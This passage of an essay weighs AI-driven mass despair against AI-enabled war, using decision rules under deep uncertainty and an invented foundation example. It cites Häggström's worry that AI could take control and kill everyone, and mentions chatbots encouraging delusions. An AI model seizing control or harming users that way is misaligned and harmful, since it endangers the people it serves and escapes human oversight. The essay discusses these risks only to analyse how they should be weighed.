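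Their reports could also be misleading. People adapt to poor circumstances, and someone who has never been needed may not know what they are missing. But a happy person without a purpose has probably lost less than someone with moderate depression, who loses happiness and often purpose too. Anyone who counts this world as a catastrophe comparable to a great war must believe that purpose is worth a large share of a life, even to people who don't miss it.

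### Which danger each consideration favours

If only the health of people now alive matters, despair caused by AI could be a larger danger than technological warfare, even if it caused no extra suicides. The nuclear experts' forecast implied between 25,000 and 700,000 expected deaths a year. At 50 years of life lost per death, that is 1.3 million to 35 million disability-adjusted life years. AI would have to raise the world's burden of depression by between 2 and 62 percent to match this, and the rise in major depression since 2019 is well inside that range. AI accounts for only part of the nuclear risk, which lowers the threshold, but including engineered pandemics would raise it by an uncertain amount.

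Setting a high neutral point, the level of wellbeing above which a life is worth living, strengthens the case that mass despair is worse than war. So does adding up small losses across a billion users. Giving priority to extreme suffering strengthens that case only if much of the harm is severe. War looks worse to someone who agrees with Scanlon that many small losses can't add up to outweigh a much larger loss to one person, or who thinks contented people without a purpose have lost little.

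Parfit's argument can outweigh all of these. Anyone who accepts it has reason to worry more about war, which seems more likely than despair to end humanity or cripple it permanently, mainly because an engineered pathogen could conceivably kill everyone. Someone who rejects the argument and thinks severe depression is about as bad as the public does has good reason to take despair at least as seriously as war.

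## How to choose between the two under deep uncertainty

People who agree on how bad each danger would be still need to know how likely it is. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people can calculate the odds, as with dice, or estimate them from past records, as insurers do with house fires. Under uncertainty they can't, usually because the situation is so unusual that there are no similar cases to learn from.

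Next year's suicide total is close to a risk in Knight's sense, meaning that its probability can be estimated, because the rate changes slowly. A great war between countries whose defences depend on AI is uncertain in Knight's sense, and so is mass despair in a world that no longer needs workers. Sunstein (2024) recounts in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that John Maynard Keynes used "the prospect of a European war" as an example of something nobody can put a probability on.

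Some economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman thought we can treat people as if they gave every event a probability, since their choices reveal how likely they think it is. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He accepts that complete ignorance is rare. People can often say that a probability is between 1 and 5 percent, for example, but not where in that range it falls, which he calls bounded uncertainty.

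Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's concept of uncertainty. It also covers disagreement about causes, such as whether despair makes war more likely, and about values, such as how many cases of depression are as bad as a death.

### An invented example

Suppose a foundation can afford only one large programme. Its advisers estimate a 5 to 40 percent chance that AI will cause a wave of despair that kills 2 million people, and a 0.1 to 2 percent chance that it will cause a war that kills 500 million. These numbers are invented, but real forecasts of catastrophe also differ by a factor of ten or more.

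Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 100,000 to 800,000 expected deaths from despair and 500,000 to 10 million from war. Despair is more likely on every estimate, but war could kill far more people in the worst case. The foundation can pay for either a mental health programme or a peace programme. The mental health programme would halve expected deaths from despair, saving 50,000 to 400,000 expected lives, and the peace programme would halve expected deaths from war, saving 250,000 to 5 million.

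### What the rules recommend

Calculating expected value requires a single probability for each danger. If the foundation uses the middle of each range, 22.5 percent for despair and 1.05 percent for war, the expected losses are 450,000 and 5.25 million respectively, so it should choose peace.

There is no good reason to use the middle of a probability range. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary to treat possibilities as equally likely just because nobody knows which is more likely. The middle also depends on which average is used. For a range of 0.1 to 2 percent, the arithmetic mean is 1.05 percent and the geometric mean is about 0.45 percent.

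Expected value also works best for people who make many similar bets, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Knight made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A society that loses half a billion people in one war can't make up for it with good luck in later decisions.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people keep the whole range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value in that range. This fits how many people bet in a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather win $10 for drawing black than for drawing red, but they would also rather win $10 for drawing "red or yellow" than for "black or yellow". No single set of odds explains both choices, because the first implies that black is likelier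 than red and the second implies the opposite. Both choices make sense if people judge each bet by its least favourable mix of balls.

The foundation's worst case combines the highest probability of despair with the highest probability of war. In that case, the peace programme would leave 5.8 million expected deaths and the mental health programme 10.4 million, so the foundation should choose the peace programme.

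Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that people who choose in this way behave absurdly over time. They may let money they have already spent affect their decisions, or refuse free information. For example, suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias out of sight. The fair coin has a 50 percent chance of heads. If the friend then reveals that both coins landed the same way up, the chance that the fair coin shows heads becomes equal to the other coin's unknown chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A person who always assumes the worst would rather not have been told. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unclear.

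Economists credit the minimax regret rule to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake may be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary or be useless, but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the loss of the lake as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. If the treatment would have worked, doing nothing causes a regret of 7. If it was unnecessary or useless, using it causes a regret of 5. Someone who follows the rule therefore treats the lake. Someone who only wants to avoid the worst case doesn't, because losing the lake and harming the animals would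 score −17.

Minimax regret strongly favours peace. The foundation's greatest regret is 0.15 million expected lives if it chooses peace and 4.95 million if it chooses mental health. Regret from choosing peace reaches 0.15 million when despair is as likely as possible and war as unlikely as possible.

A simpler rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it a terrible idea for most regulation because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted version in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He would use it only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they might give up, face an alternative with an unacceptable outcome, and consider only realistic threats. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads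 to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who doesn't know the odds should take the second option, because the extra $50 isn't worth that risk.

The foundation can't use Gardiner's rule, which applies only when people care little about what they give up. If it chooses peace and the wave of despair comes, a million people may die whom the other programme would have saved, and nobody should consider that a minor loss. The rule suits measures that require giving up almost nothing, such as promising that only humans will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Sunstein objects that such cases are trivial, since people should obviously spend a dollar to avoid an unknown chance of catastrophe.

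Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by guarding against it. In the example, war would kill 250 times as many people as despair, so this approach favours peace even though that means giving up a chance to save a million people. But someone who used only these two questions would give the same answer even if the chance of war were one in a trillion.

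Precaution can also conflict with common sense. Suppose two programmes leave the same chance of a great war, but one leaves fewer people depressed. Under one version of the precautionary principle, both are acceptable because they are equally likely to lead to catastrophe, although one is plainly better. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends Martin Peterson's earlier proof of this conflict to cases where people can't compare all the probabilities or values. A defender could use the number of depressed people as a tiebreaker, but Stewart finds that another version of the principle also conflicts with accepted rules of choice.

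Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision-making for problems such as planning a city's water supply. Planners test a strategy in many possible futures, find out where it fails and revise it. The foundation could test 16 futures, combining probabilities of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent for despair with 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 percent for war. Funding peace is the better choice in all of them except the one where despair has a 40 percent chance and war only 0.1 percent. The foundation might therefore fund peace but agree to move the money if surveys begin to point towards that future. The weakness of this method is that the result depends on which futures planners choose to test, and they can only test those they have imagined. If they included more futures in which war was very unlikely, funding peace would be the better choice less often.

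The philosopher Hilary Greaves has argued that we may be clueless about whether an action does more good than harm, because its long-run effects could outweigh everything we can foresee. Sometimes we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no sensible way to weigh them. Stewart mentions the worry that foreign aid for schools and clinics may free a dictator to spend more on the army. The mental health programme could similarly help people resist a demagogue, or give them the energy to join a war. If Greaves is right, the foundation may not know whether either programme would help in the long run.

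Cluelessness applies to almost every important choice, including doing nothing, so it doesn't favour either programme. But it should make the foundation less confident in its calculations. The foundation still has good reason to count the lives it can expect to save soon, unless it thinks the unknown effects should outweigh them.

### Counting illness

Now suppose the foundation counts illness as well as deaths and estimates the harm from the despair at 20 million death-equivalents instead of 2 million. At the exchange rate based on disability weights, the extra 18 million equals about 450 million people with moderate depression for five years. The expected loss from despair rises to between 1 and 8 million death-equivalents, while the expected loss from war stays between 0.5 and 10 million.

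For each rule, the table shows the programme it favours, the figure for war or the peace programme, and the figure for despair or the mental health programme. All figures are in millions except the number of futures.

| Rule | What the figures measure | Deaths only | Illness counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, middle by addition | Expected loss from each danger | Peace: 5.25 and 0.45 | Peace: 5.25 and 4.5 |
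| Expected value, middle by multiplication | Expected loss from each danger | Peace: 2.2 and 0.3 | Mental health: 2.2 and 2.8 |
| Lowest expected value in the range | Greatest expected loss remaining after each programme | Peace: 5.8 and 10.4 | Peace: 13 and 14 |
| Minimax regret | Greatest regret from each programme | Peace: 0.15 and 4.95 | Peace: 3.75 and 4.5 |
| Robust decision-making | Futures in which each programme is better | Peace: 15 and 1 | Peace: 9 and 7 |

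The decision rules mostly give the same answer when the foundation counts only deaths. When it also counts illness, the answer can depend even on which of two kinds of average it uses. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but counting illness makes the loss from despair ten times as large. The two dangers would be just as close if the foundation counted only deaths but assumed a war that killed 50 million people instead of 500 million. So two people who argue about which danger is larger may agree on the probabilities but disagree about how bad depression is, or about how large a war to imagine.

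Small changes to other inputs can also reverse a close result. When illness is counted, minimax regret favours peace only if the highest estimate for the chance of war is above 1.7 percent. If that estimate falls from 2 to 1 percent, the rule clearly favours mental health. Forecasters' estimates in real surveys differ by more than this.

The foundation should also count the illness that war causes. If the war left a billion survivors moderately depressed for five years, that would add 40 million death-equivalents to its toll. The greatest regret from choosing mental health would rise from 4.5 to 4.9 million, slightly strengthening the case for peace.

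The example also assumes that the two dangers are separate, whereas Bales describes harms that interact. If halving despair also reduced the expected loss from war by a tenth, the greatest regret would be 3.5 million from choosing mental health and 3.8 million from choosing peace, so even this weak link would reverse the answer.

The foundation's choice under minimax regret can also depend on an option it rejects. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, connects this kind of inconsistency with unclear probabilities. Suppose a third programme would prevent three quarters of the loss from despair but make war a tenth more likely, perhaps because it takes money from weapons inspections. Its greatest regret would be 5.25 million, so the foundation would reject it. But if despair were likely and war unlikely, the third programme would do so much better than peace that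 the greatest regret from choosing peace would rise to 5.7 million. The greatest regret from choosing mental health would stay at 4.5 million, so the foundation would switch from peace to mental health.

Splitting the budget makes the choice less sensitive to small changes in the foundation's estimates. If half the budget does half as much good, the foundation can minimise its greatest possible regret by spending about 55 percent on peace and 45 percent on mental health. If it counts only deaths, it would spend about 97 percent on peace under the same rule. If it maximised expected value instead, it would spend everything on whichever programme looked slightly better, and a small change in its estimates could move the whole budget to the other.

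### A larger danger can be a worse place to spend money

The example assumes, for simplicity, that the same budget could halve either danger, which is probably its least realistic part. If the peace programme reduced the danger of war by only 5 percent, it would save between 25,000 and 500,000 expected lives. The mental health programme would save between 50,000 and 400,000, counting only deaths. If illness were also counted, the mental health programme would be at least as good on every estimate in the ranges, although war might still be the larger danger.

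The effect of funding also varies within each danger. No foundation knows how to make two nuclear powers trust each other, but one could pay for better screening of DNA orders, which experts consider a useful safeguard against engineered epidemics. AI companies have made chatbots much less likely to encourage delusions, while Australia has had great difficulty keeping teenagers off social media. A foundation would do better to compare specific projects like these than to choose between the two dangers in general.

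The choice also depends on how much other people are already doing about each problem. The first few researchers on a problem can often pick the easiest and most useful projects, so extra money usually achieves more in a neglected field. Governments spend heavily on deterring wars and treating depression, but parts of both fields could still be neglected. A small grant to test language models as advisers in a nuclear crisis might do more good than the same grant to a large peace organisation, even if the organisation does excellent work.

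Governments can reduce some harms after they begin. If a government responded to the wave of despair and shortened the average illness from five years to two, the total harm would fall from 20 million death-equivalents to about 9 million. Diplomats may stop a war before it reaches its worst, but they can't reverse the deaths it has already caused. This is a reason to spend more on preventing war and to keep some money in reserve for responding to despair.

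Psychological harm from AI usually gives earlier signals than technological warfare does. Researchers can ask people how they feel every month, or pay some of them to give up chatbots for a few weeks. They can't run an experiment on nuclear war, and the first clear sign that deterrence has failed may be the war itself. Near misses give some warning, but governments may keep them secret for decades.

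Sunstein points out that waiting for better information can turn uncertainty into risk but also has drawbacks. For the foundation, a good study of despair could be worth waiting for. Minimax regret would clearly favour peace, even counting illness, if the study narrowed the probability of despair to between 5 and 10 percent, but would favour mental health if the range were 30 to 40 percent. A study is unlikely to narrow the range for war nearly as much.

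Early signals help only if researchers look for them and someone acts on what they find. The evidence can also come late, as it did with Facebook, and so can the harm, as in Greenland. A foundation that plans to wait for evidence about despair should therefore pay people to collect it now.

Another way to choose is to look for programmes that do some good even if they fail at their main purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defended such "dual purpose" policies, giving the example of measures that slow climate change and also reduce local pollution. An income for people who lose their jobs to AI would similarly help them even if it did nothing to prevent suicides or calm political anger. But a programme with two modest benefits may still do less good than one that is very effective at a single task.

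### Risking everything

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies that release increasingly powerful models are taking a similar gamble with all of humanity, but with unknown odds, vastly greater stakes and without asking the people at risk. He recognises that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but still thinks the companies have a stronger duty to hold back than the taxi driver does.

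Häggström mainly worries that AI itself could take control and kill everyone, which is different from both despair and war between people. But his argument applies well to some military uses of AI. A general who automates retaliation gains a few minutes and risks a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people, most of whom never agreed to that risk. The argument applies less well to chatbots, because they comfort some people, adults can usually stop using them, and even a disastrous chatbot would be very unlikely to kill everyone. Consent is weaker for children and for people who have become dependent on chatbots, so companies still owe them special care.

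The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th. The same problem arises if generals accept a chance of war they consider small every time a country automates another part of its defences.

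### Whether tiny chances should dominate

People know how to think about a risk as small as a 1 percent chance of death, but it is much harder to know what to do about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Häggström calculates that such a chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, and counting them raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives. By this calculation, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is as bad as the foundation's highest estimate for war.

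Häggström doesn't think expected value settles such cases. He compares them to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything they would give up. Taken literally, the same reasoning could stop someone from crossing the street. A chance encounter there could conceivably lead to a world war, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start one in 1914.

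Ignoring probabilities below some limit, the obvious solution, can leave out small risks that add up to a serious one. If 10,000 laboratories each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of releasing a terrible pathogen, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 percent. A rule that lets each laboratory ignore its own risk would let all of them ignore the 1 percent risk they create together.

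The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid this kind of difficulty. Suppose someone can choose between a certain, great benefit and a 99 percent chance of one many times greater. Taking the chance seems reasonable. But after about 1,400 such trades, the person has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting anything. To avoid that outcome, they must at some point refuse an enormous improvement because of a slight increase in risk, or else deny that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement.

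Advocates of precaution mostly avoid the issue by considering only realistic threats, and Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle agree on this restriction. Sunstein finds this puzzling, since dismissing a threat as unrealistic requires some idea of its probability. The restriction is still useful in practice. An engineered pandemic has a known mechanism, and people have already tried to use biological weapons. No known mechanism or past attempt supports the claim that some unspecified chain of events will turn a new chatbot feature into human extinction.

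Tiny probabilities also give less support to ranking war above despair than they first appear to. Anyone who counts a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction from war must also count one from despair, since people who prefer artificial companions might conceivably stop having children and never start again. The comparison would then depend on whether that chance is closer to one in a billion or one in a trillion, which nobody can tell. The stronger argument for ranking war first relies on larger probabilities. The superforecasters' 0.01 percent chance that an engineered pathogen causes extinction would mean 820,000 expected deaths among people now alive, slightly more than the foundation's highest estimate for deaths from despair.

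The foundation's estimates for war itself, 0.1 to 2 percent, aren't tiny in this sense. People buy insurance against less likely disasters. Someone who rejects Pascal's Wager, ignores one-in-a-billion chances and counts only people now alive still has good reason to take a 1 percent chance of losing 500 million of them very seriously.
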